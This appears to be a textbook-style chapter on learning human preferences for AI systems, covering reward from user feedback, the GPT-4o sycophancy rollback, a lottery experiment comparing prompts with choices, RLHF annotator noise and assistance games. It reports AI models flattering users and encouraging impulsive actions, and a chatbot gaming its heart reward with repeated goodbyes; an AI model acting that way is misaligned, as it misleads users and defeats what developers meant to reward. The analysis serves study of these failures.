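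In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the version that gave them no weight, or roughly 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Its tone became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score, assigned by a model trained on expert judgments, fell by 16%. A version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

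The chatbot also began saying goodbye too often. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of messages with the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye in reply after reply, including to people who had typed gibberish. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to return the following week. That link held when users gave hearts for their own reasons, but it may not hold for hearts that a chatbot has learned to attract.

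### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flattery is harder to notice than unwanted goodbyes, because users may like it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

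The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed.

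Before the launch, OpenAI got good results from its automated tests and from an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, quoting a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, and that the company overruled the team when tests showed that users kept coming back.

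By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout, early use and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Suppose someone tells ChatGPT late at night, after an argument with their manager, that they are going to resign by email. They may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that admires their courage, and a thumbs-down or no rating to one that suggests waiting until morning. A month later, they might reverse both ratings, but the training data contains only the original ones. Complaints would not reveal the problem either, since a user who enjoys an answer has no reason to correct it. Dana, the midnight scroller, shows a similar gap between what she does at night and what she says in the morning, but here a company was training its product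 on ratings that many people gave in the moment.

The ratings can't be the only cause of the flattery. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving strange emails in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them better than any person had. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem and that fully addressing it would take substantial changes to how companies train models.

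OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That August, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness.

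Long-term satisfaction is hard to infer from behaviour, though. Return visits cover a longer period than a thumbs-up, but people also return to things they wish they used less, and return visits were part of the evidence that had favoured the flattering model. To find out whether users still endorse an answer a month later, a company would probably have to ask them. OpenAI plans, among other changes, to invite volunteers to try new models before launch and give their opinions directly, which would partly meet this need.

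## Choices against written instructions: a 2026 experiment

A company that can't infer what people want from their behaviour can ask them, but people may not be good at saying it. Economists distinguish between revealed preferences (what a person's choices suggest they want) and stated preferences (what the person says they want). In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested which of the two better helps an AI agent predict what someone will choose next. In their opening example, which resembles the traveller with the tight connection, someone asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and may end up with an extremely long layover.

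The 267 participants, all adults in the United States, first chose between two lotteries 13 times. In some pairs one lottery was clearly better, while in others the two were close or had up to four possible prizes each. Each participant then wrote a prompt, in their own words, for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their 13 choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the prompt. Later they chose for themselves in 13 new pairs.

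Two agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict the new choices. One had only the participant's 13 earlier choices, and the other had only the prompt the participant had written. At the end, the experimenters paid out one lottery, chosen by either the participant or an agent, so a careless prompt could cost the participant money. Participants did not know that their new choices would serve as the test, so they had no reason to make those choices match their prompts.

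### What choices conveyed that prompts did not

The agent given the choices correctly predicted 74% of the new decisions, compared with 71% for the agent given the prompt. Random guessing would get about 50%. The gap between the two agents was statistically significant and appeared even in the easy pairs, where the agent given the choices got 99% right and the other got 95%.

Ellis and Huang also repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4:

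| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's prompt | 71% | 72% |
| The participant's 13 choices | 74% | 74% |
| A description the same model wrote from those choices | 73% | 71% |
| The prompt and the choices | 72% | 74% |

The third row helps explain the gap. Claude's description is also text, but it predicted the new choices about as well as the participant's earlier choices did. So the main problem seems to be that people find it hard to describe their own preferences, not that words can't convey them. Even on the first 13 pairs, which participants had just judged, their prompts reproduced only 70% of their decisions, while Claude's descriptions reproduced 80%. Their prompts were also much shorter, averaging 239 characters against 1,546 for Claude's descriptions.

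GPT-5.4 also had trouble writing good descriptions. Its descriptions worked no better than the participants' own, but it got 74% right when it used Claude's.

A much simpler method did as well as either model. Ellis and Huang fitted a noisy-rationality formula to each person's first 13 choices, with one number for how much the person disliked risk and another for how reliably they chose. The formula predicted 75% of the new choices, which is not significantly different from 74%.

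### Sure money and long shots

Six of the 13 pairs in each set tested for patterns like those that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. One participant might face these two choices:

- $3 for certain, or an 80% chance of $4
- a 25% chance of $3, or a 20% chance of $4

Many people take the sure $3 in the first pair and the 20% chance of $4 in the second. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, doesn't allow this combination. It values a lottery by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding up the results. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, someone who prefers the sure $3 must have

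u($3) > 0.8 × u($4).

The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × u($3) > 0.2 × u($4),

so the same person should take the 25% chance of $3.

Suppose a participant who switches writes, "I prefer the safer option." An agent following this prompt correctly takes the sure $3, then wrongly takes the 25% chance of $3. For the agent to get both right, the participant would have to write something like "take guaranteed money, but if both options are long shots, go for the bigger prize." Few people would notice this pattern in their own choices. An agent that sees the choices has an example of each kind, even if no one can explain the pattern.

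The results are consistent with this account. Ellis and Huang counted how many of four possible reversals each participant showed, in either direction. For participants who showed none, the agents did almost as well from prompts (77%) as from choices (78%). For those who showed all four, the figures were 61% from prompts and 67% from choices. These are regression estimates, and the evidence that the gap widens with more reversals is only marginally significant.

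Some of those reversals may be careless mistakes. Someone who picked every lottery by tossing a coin would show about two of the four patterns on average. Only 25% of participants showed none. The noisy-rationality formula treats every reversal as random error, yet it predicted as well as the agent that had the choices.

### Picking the worse channel

Before making their new choices, participants decided whether an agent acting for them should use their prompt or their earlier choices, and 61% picked the earlier choices. On average, the agent that used earlier choices predicted the new ones better, both for these participants and for those who picked their prompt.

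About 36% of participants picked the agent that turned out worse for them. This share was 29% among those who picked the agent based on their choices and 47% among those who picked the one based on their written prompt. Most participants (82%) chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other. Those who picked the prompt-based agent expected it, on average, to predict better, but it predicted worse. They had also written less useful prompts than the people who picked the choice-based agent.

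When participants explained their decision, 76% mentioned the AI's ability, but only 49% mentioned their own ability to communicate what they wanted. Giving users a setting to choose between their past choices and their written instructions may therefore not help them much. A developer could instead hold back a few of a user's past choices and check whether the remaining choices or the instructions predict them better, though 13 choices would leave few for testing.

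### When the prompt and the choices disagree

Claude was less accurate when given both the prompt and the choices than when given the choices alone. The prompt-only and choices-only agents had agreed on 74% of predictions. When they disagreed, the agent given both followed the prompt about two-thirds of the time, although the prompt-only predictions were more often wrong. GPT-5.4 gave the choices more weight, and adding the prompt did not reduce its accuracy. Ellis and Huang suggest that Anthropic's training puts more emphasis on a user's stated goals, but they did not test this explanation.

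Claude's habit lowered its score, but it isn't obviously bad. Someone might write "don't gamble with my money" because they regret gambling earlier. An agent that copied the gambling would be ignoring an instruction meant to correct it. In the experiment, the agent's choice counts as right whenever it matches the person's next choice, so if that person gambled again, following the instruction would count as a mistake.

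The same scoring rule affects the main result. Ellis and Huang chose a setting without some of the usual reasons people's actions differ from their words, such as temptation and the wish to look good. They acknowledge that when those are present, it is unclear which preference is the true one. Dana's late-night scrolling is such a case. Even with lotteries, a reversal may be a mistake that the person would correct if someone pointed it out, and an agent that learns from choices will repeat it.

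The test also resembled the choices more than it resembled the prompt, since both the test and the choices consisted of pairs of lotteries. Several of the new pairs were slight variations on the old ones or the same pair with prizes about ten times as large. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people can favour different bets when choosing than when pricing, so a test that asked participants to price lotteries might have given a different result. A written principle might also carry over better than the choices to an unfamiliar kind of decision, which this experiment did not include.

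The gap of three percentage points is also small, equal to less than half a decision per person over 13 choices. Judging from the overall figures, the agent given the choices was right only about 56% of the time when the two agents disagreed. Participants also wrote their prompts without help, and an interviewer asking follow-up questions might have learned more about their preferences.

### Other kinds of choice

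*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result to the lottery experiment. In 15 comparisons each, 50 people who handle email at work chose which of two emails they would rather have an AI draft. They then ranked four factors by importance. Urgency came first, with an average rank of 2.06, but had almost no overall relation to their choices. The effort of writing the email, with an average rank of 2.18, was the strongest predictor. A simple rule predicted 57.7% of choices when it weighted the factors by what people said, 58.9% when it weighted them equally, and 61.3% when it used weights taken from their behaviour.

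Those two average ranks are very close, so calling urgency people's top priority overstates the mismatch. Urgency may also have made people want help more with some emails and less with others. Participants tended to want help more with urgent routine messages than with urgent unfamiliar ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Ratings of chatbot answers give less support for observing people's behaviour over asking them what they prefer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people, who had first said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. A model that used no personal information correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of answers. Adding a person's stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy, and neither did adding tastes inferred from their ratings in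 other conversations. Improving the general model raised accuracy by 1.11 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues learned more from people's specific requests than from their broad priorities. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when rating later ones. The relative importance they gave to the listed qualities didn't predict this. But using specific requests raised accuracy by only 0.13 points.

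The results may differ from those for lotteries partly because chatbot answers can vary in more ways. A simple lottery consists of a few prizes and probabilities, while two chatbot answers can differ in length, tone, layout, facts and much else, so it is hard to tell from one rating which difference mattered. Participants had a median of six conversations, and estimates of how much a person cared about each feature based on one half of those conversations were hardly related to estimates based on the other half.

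### Showing people the inferences

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) addresses this problem by putting the system's guesses into plain language and letting people correct them. A language model looks at many pairs of options, such as films, and lists reasons someone might prefer either one. It groups these reasons into ten named dimensions, including emotional depth, humour and action. Another step scores every film on each dimension. The program learns a person's tastes as ten weights, instead of using all 4,096 numbers in the underlying model's representation of a film.

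In two experiments, 449 people chose between films and 450 chose which of two responses to a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. Each person made 20 choices. One group only made choices, while the program showed the other two groups three inferences after each choice, such as "You aren't into action intensity." One of these groups could keep or remove each inference, and the other could move it along a five-step scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The program then fitted weights to the choices while keeping them close to the inferences that people had kept or changed.

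For the group that only made choices, the named dimensions predicted choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Random directions are a weak comparison, but the named dimensions also beat ten unnamed dimensions from a standard statistical method for dilemmas and did about as well for films. Naming the dimensions therefore made the program's guesses readable without making them less accurate.

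The effect of people's corrections was smaller and less even. This table shows the change in accuracy compared with using the named dimensions and choices alone:

| Domain and type of correction | Settings tuned afterwards | Settings used during the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 points | +1.8 points |
| Dilemmas, five-step scale | +2.3 points | +1.1 points (not significant) |
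| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 points (not significant) | +0.1 points (not significant) |
| Films, five-step scale | +2.6 points | +0.5 points (not significant) |

The settings control how strongly the corrections affect the weights, and the effect was too strong during the experiment. Wojtowicz and colleagues got the better results with settings they chose using some participants' data and then tested on others. A developer would need a pilot study to find suitable settings for each new subject. Corrections helped most when the program had seen only a few choices.

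Participants preferred the profiles that included their corrections in every case. People who kept or removed inferences about films clearly preferred the corrected summary, even though their corrections did not improve prediction. They may have recognised statements they had just approved, or the summary may have described the taste they would like to have. In either case, a user's approval of a profile is weak evidence that it will predict their choices.

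The method combines some strengths of choosing and writing. Reacting to "You aren't into action intensity" is easier than describing one's taste in films from scratch, and a correction can clarify which of several possible reasons led to a choice. If a traveller picks an expensive train and the assistant infers that she likes first class, she can tell it that she wanted the longer connection. But she could do that only if connection time were one of the dimensions offered, and participants in these experiments couldn't add their own.

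People could also use corrections to mark a choice as a mistake, which the system cannot learn from choices alone. The experiments did not test this use, because they judged corrections by how well they predicted other choices. If someone removed an inference because she regretted the choice behind it, but kept choosing the same way, her correction would have lowered the program's score.

The program also preselected its own guess on the five-step scale. A participant with no settled view on historical authenticity in films could leave that guess in place, and the system would then record it as the participant's stated preference.

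## Training on comparisons made by paid annotators

Most people could read two apologies and say which is better, though few could write down what makes an apology sincere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this ability. Annotators, who are usually paid, compare outputs, and developers train a model to produce more outputs like the ones the annotators chose. In the lottery experiment, each agent served the person whose choices it had seen. RLHF instead uses many annotators' choices to train one model, which then serves people who made none of those choices.

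### From picks to a backflip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It is unclear how to write a reward function for a backflip, and a person has no easy way to demonstrate one with a robot's joints, but anyone can see which of two clumsy jumps comes closer. The method repeats four steps:

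1. The policy moves the robot, and the program cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the result.
2. A person watches both clips and picks the better one, or marks them as equally good or impossible to compare.
3. The program adjusts a reward model so that its scores fit the picks.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to earn higher scores from the reward model, and the new behaviour supplies clips for the next comparisons.

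The third step uses the noisy-rationality formula for two options, with β set to 1 and each clip's total predicted reward as its utility. Suppose the totals are 1 for clip 1 and 0 for clip 2, so the predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 is 0.73. If she does, the model's error is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If she picks clip 2, the error is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31, and training raises clip 2's total relative to clip 1's. A tie counts as half a pick for each clip, and the program discards pairs the person could not compare. The program also allows for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

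The backflips took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and knew exactly what they wanted to see. For most of the standard robot tasks, contractors read a description of one or two sentences and then compared clips, taking three to five seconds over each pair. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward function. In the racing game Enduro, the program learned more from human comparisons than from the game's own score. It rarely overtook other cars by chance, but people gave it credit for getting closer to them.

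People had to keep comparing clips throughout training, because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have already compared. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons collected at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies never ended.

### The move to language models

Researchers at OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019, then used it to train them to summarize text in 2020 and to follow instructions in 2022. For language models, annotators compare two answers to the same request instead of two clips.

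Developers have since added several variants. Direct preference optimisation (2023) trains the language model directly on the picks, without a separate reward model. Rubric-based reward models score answers on explicit criteria, such as correctness. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used people's picks to learn how much each criterion should count when a chatbot draws on what it remembers about a user. Its model predicted 72.8% of clear preferences, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge. Developers also use AI judges and, for tasks such as mathematics, rewards that a program can check. People often still check the results. For *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three people compared 150 pairs of answers from a model before and after training.

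Ghafouri and colleagues say that human judgments remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Helpfulness and harmfulness are harder to judge than a backflip, because an annotator comparing answers must first decide what "helpful" or "harmful" means.

### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether annotators' responses express preferences at all before combining them. They distinguish four types of response. The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. Each row shows one person's scores for the same chatbot answer.

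| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a wish to complete the task | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
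| Measurement artefact | Inattention or confusion about the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Train on it |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), he studied Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Answers to a question about whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business fitted almost perfectly a model in which some people never changed their minds and everyone else answered at random. Converse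 concluded that many people had no opinion but gave an answer anyway.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is often easier than taking a position on housing policy. They expect most problems to arise when annotators judge abstract, unfamiliar or value-laden matters.

### Testing whether an answer is stable

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests to tell genuine preferences from the other types:

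- The annotator rates the same item again later. A different answer suggests a non-attitude.
- The annotator rates the same content in different words. A different answer suggests a constructed preference.
- The annotator sees the options in a different order. A different pick suggests a shortcut, such as favouring whichever comes first.
- The annotator rates several items that involve the same value. Unrelated answers suggest that they have no clear position on it.

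An annotator can pass all four tests and still answer a different question from the one the developer intended. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, and each may apply their own meaning consistently. To detect this, developers would have to interview annotators or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures can't show how common non-attitudes are, because they leave out consistent ratings. The classification depended partly on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings,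 thanks and similar content therefore counted as non-attitudes, while none of the four on value-laden topics did. PRISM participants could see answers from several models side by side, so a greeting's score may have partly depended on the answers next to it.

In PluriHarms, the other dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. The researchers judged that three pairs of requests differed only in wording. People usually rated the two versions within 15 points of each other, but 17% of the time the ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version.

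Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by about 13 points. Both figures seem too high for that claim. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so dropping the latter would move the overall mean by only about half as much. The researchers don't explain how they reached 18.6%. In the appendix, they simulate panels of five annotators and count 17 flipped verdicts when only the more consistent half vote, and 11 when only the less consistent half do. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%, and the two counts together are about 18.7%.

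This analysis also uses "inconsistent" in a different sense, to describe people whose ratings vary a lot within one theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of their own ratings. Someone who rates a request for safety advice as harmless and a request for encouragement as very harmful would look inconsistent, even though the distinction is sensible. Filtering could therefore remove some careful annotators. It would also change the standard the model learns, because the less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings on average. A model trained without them would probably refuse more requests. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether that model would be better.

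Both datasets consist of ratings, and comparisons might be more stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and fell to 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons that difference could be chance. They were probably more likely to have a preference than an annotator judging answers to a stranger's questions.

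### What a 75% pick rate could mean

A defender of RLHF could accept that annotators' choices are unstable and still train on them. If an annotator chooses answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, which a reward model can represent. With β = 1, the two-option formula gives a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat a constructed preference, where a person gives weight to different legitimate considerations on different occasions. They object that the same percentage can include answers from people with no preference, or reflect things a model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the answers. Suppose A wins 75% of the comparisons. Here are three possible explanations:

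- Every annotator slightly prefers A and picks it three times out of four.
- Half the annotators always pick A, and the other half pick at random.
- Nobody cares, and everyone picks the answer on the left, which happened to be A three times out of four.

The reward model learns the same gap in each case, but repeating the comparisons would distinguish the cases. Annotators with a slight preference would make the same pick twice 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The mixed group would do so 75% of the time, the average of 100% and 50%. If everyone picks the left-hand answer, swapping the sides would reverse every pick.

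A more detailed noise model, with separate settings for each annotator and item, could capture some of this. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that an answer with no information about someone's values should be treated differently from one that depends on wording. They also doubt that errors average out, since the less consistent annotators in PluriHarms leaned in one direction. They don't think inattention explains all the inconsistencies, because some remained among people who passed attention checks.

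Standard accuracy checks may not reveal how much wrong picks damage a reward model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained small reward models on a public set of comparisons after reversing some of the picks at random. Reversing 10% of the picks lowered the models' accuracy at predicting picks by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved once 16% of picks were reversed for one model and 33% for another. Errors in the closest comparisons, where annotators are presumably least sure of their picks, did much more harm than errors in the clearest ones.

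### When annotators differ for reasons the model never sees

Annotators with firm, genuine preferences can also mislead a reward model if its input leaves out the reasons their preferences differ. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. It could be an annotator's income, the day of the week or the instructions a particular group received.

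Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value when an answer mentions the grants, and the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning them is worth

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points

on average. But 80% of the picks go against it, so the reward model learns to leave the grants out.

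Annotators' choices show which answer each person prefers but not by how much, and collecting more choices would not fix this. Suppose half the annotators gain 3 points from an answer and half lose 1, for an average of +1. If half gained 1 and half lost 3 instead, the average would be −1. The choices would split 50–50 in both cases, so no algorithm could use them to determine whether the answer does more good than harm.

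Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved what standard training does with such data. Given unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against every answer in the set, counting a match against itself as half a win. Their proof uses three answers:

| Answer | Value to annotators | Average value | Borda count |
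|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of them, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of them, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

The people who get only 1 from B are among those who get nothing from A. A therefore wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of its comparisons with C, while B wins 90% of its comparisons with C. A's Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or 0.57, and B's is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9)/3, or 0.60. The reward model ranks B first, even though A has the highest average value and most people prefer it to either alternative.

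Annotators who understood this rule would have a reason to lie. If the 60% who like A pretended to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.40 and A would come first.

The proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that some hidden factor may be dividing the annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons that mixed two criteria, helpfulness and harmlessness, without labels showing which one applied. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, so that the request wouldn't reveal the criterion. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of pairs. A model that predicted ranges did so in 13%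 when each answer was judged by the bottom of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

A wide range doesn't show why people disagree, though. It could result as easily from random scores for a greeting as from a real conflict between richer and poorer students. Developers would need some test of consistency to know whether people had conflicting preferences to respect.

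### Designing better annotation tasks

Repeating items is the cheapest test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators 5 to 8% of their items again, in a later session or after at least 20 others. In a job of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. Swapping the positions of the two answers in some of the repeats would also catch annotators who favour one side.

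Varying the wording takes more skill. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend preparing two versions of 10 to 15% of items and showing each version to different annotators. The versions must ask the same thing. Asking whether an answer is "accurate and complete" instead of "accurate", for example, adds a second criterion. It isn't always obvious whether two versions match. On average, people rated one of the reactor requests 15 points more harmful than the other, so they may have seen a real difference that the researchers missed.

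Annotators also need a way to say they have no preference. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other chose an answer. When both chose an answer, they agreed well. Without the tie option, annotators would presumably have guessed in many of the cases they called ties.

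The robot experiments offered both a tie and "no opinion", which mean different things. A reward model can learn from a tie that two answers are about equally good, but developers should leave out of training any pair that the annotator couldn't judge. Survey researchers disagree about whether a "no opinion" option improves data. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick and colleagues, 2002) drew on nine experiments and found that the option discouraged people from working out what they thought, without improving the quality of the answers. People with less education chose it most, so dropping those answers could change whose views the model learns. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* disputes the widely held view that the option mainly invites people to make less effort. A developer could give the option to a random half of the annotators and check whether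 they choose more consistently on repeated items than the other half.

Annotators' reasons can supply some of the hidden context. A student who writes that she needs to know how to pay for college has explained why her pick differs from the majority's. But reasons that people give after picking may be unreliable. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot answers and then explain their picks on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some defended the answer they had rejected. One participant had picked an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

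The swaps show how poorly people remember picks they made with both answers in view. Annotators could therefore give their reasons while both answers are still on the screen. Wu also suggests having them state their criteria before they pick. Doing so might change which answer they choose, so developers would need to compare their picks with those of annotators who skipped that step.

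## Assistants that learn while working alongside a person

In an assistance game, a person and a machine work on the same task, and the machine learns what the person wants while it helps. An annotator, by contrast, compares finished answers and usually never meets the people who will use the model. Both players in the game receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the general form of this game.

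A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could watch someone make coffee every morning and adopt her reward function as its own. It would then try to get coffee for itself instead of making it for her. In an assistance game, the robot's fixed aim is to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

### The parts of the game

| Part | In the train booking |
|---|---|
| States | The trains and fares on offer, and what the traveller and the assistant have done so far |
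| The person's actions | Making a request, answering a question, filling in her calendar |
| The machine's actions | Booking a ticket, asking a question, waiting |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each action is to change the situation, and how |
| Reward parameters, θ | How much she minds being late, which only she knows |
| Shared reward, R | How good each outcome is for her, given θ |
| Prior | How likely each starting situation and each θ is before play begins |
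| Discount factor, γ | How much less a later reward counts |

Each player has a policy, and the best pair of policies maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ · R(state, person's action, machine's action; θ), summed over all time steps t.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that at least one best pair needs very little memory, because it depends only on the current state and the machine's belief, meaning the probability the machine gives to each possible θ.

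### Booking now, waiting or asking

Suppose a cheap ticket has a tight connection and a safe one costs £12 more. If the traveller doesn't mind being late, the safe ticket wastes £12. If she does mind, the cheap ticket leaves her worse off by the equivalent of £30. The assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that she minds. It has three options:

- **Book now.** The cheap ticket has an expected loss of 0.3 × £30 = £9, and the safe one 0.7 × £12 = £8.40, so the assistant would book the safe one.
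- **Ask.** Reading and answering the question costs her the equivalent of £2, and the assistant then books the right ticket.
- **Wait.** By this evening she will have filled in her calendar. A morning meeting will appear there with probability 80% if she minds being late and 10% if she doesn't. The assistant would book the safe ticket if it saw a meeting and the cheap one otherwise. It would waste £12 with probability 0.7 × 0.1 and cost her £30 with probability 0.3 × 0.2, an expected loss of £2.64. Fares will also rise by £3, which makes £5.64.

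Asking is best here, but small changes to the situation give different answers.

| Situation | Book now | Wait | Ask | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | £8.40 | £5.64 | £2.00 | Ask |
| She is driving, so a question costs her £6 | £8.40 | £5.64 | £6.00 | Wait |
| The chance that she minds is only 5% | £1.50 | £4.44 | £2.00 | Book the cheap ticket |
| She can change a wrong ticket for £3 | £0.90 | £3.39 | £2.00 | Book the cheap ticket |

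The assistant doesn't need to ask about a preference just because it is unsure of it. If both tickets cost the same, the safe one would suit her whether or not she minds being late, so the assistant could book it without asking.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar calculation into language-model assistants, but without the option to wait. Its program, REVOIR, lists several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and asks it only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking.

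In simulated cooking tasks for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An assistant that always asked did about six percentage points worse than REVOIR. In a separate question-answering test with a small model, REVOIR asked less when users could correct its answers afterwards, as the last row of the table suggests it should, while the other methods asked more. Language models played all the users, so these tests don't show how well the estimated costs and answers match those of real people.

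### Why the person has a reason to teach

Many systems learn a reward first and act on it later. If the choice between two options then depends on something the system never learned, the learning stage is already over. The usual methods also assume that the person demonstrates a task the way she would do it alone, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show can be a poor way to teach.

In their example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She makes two items while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

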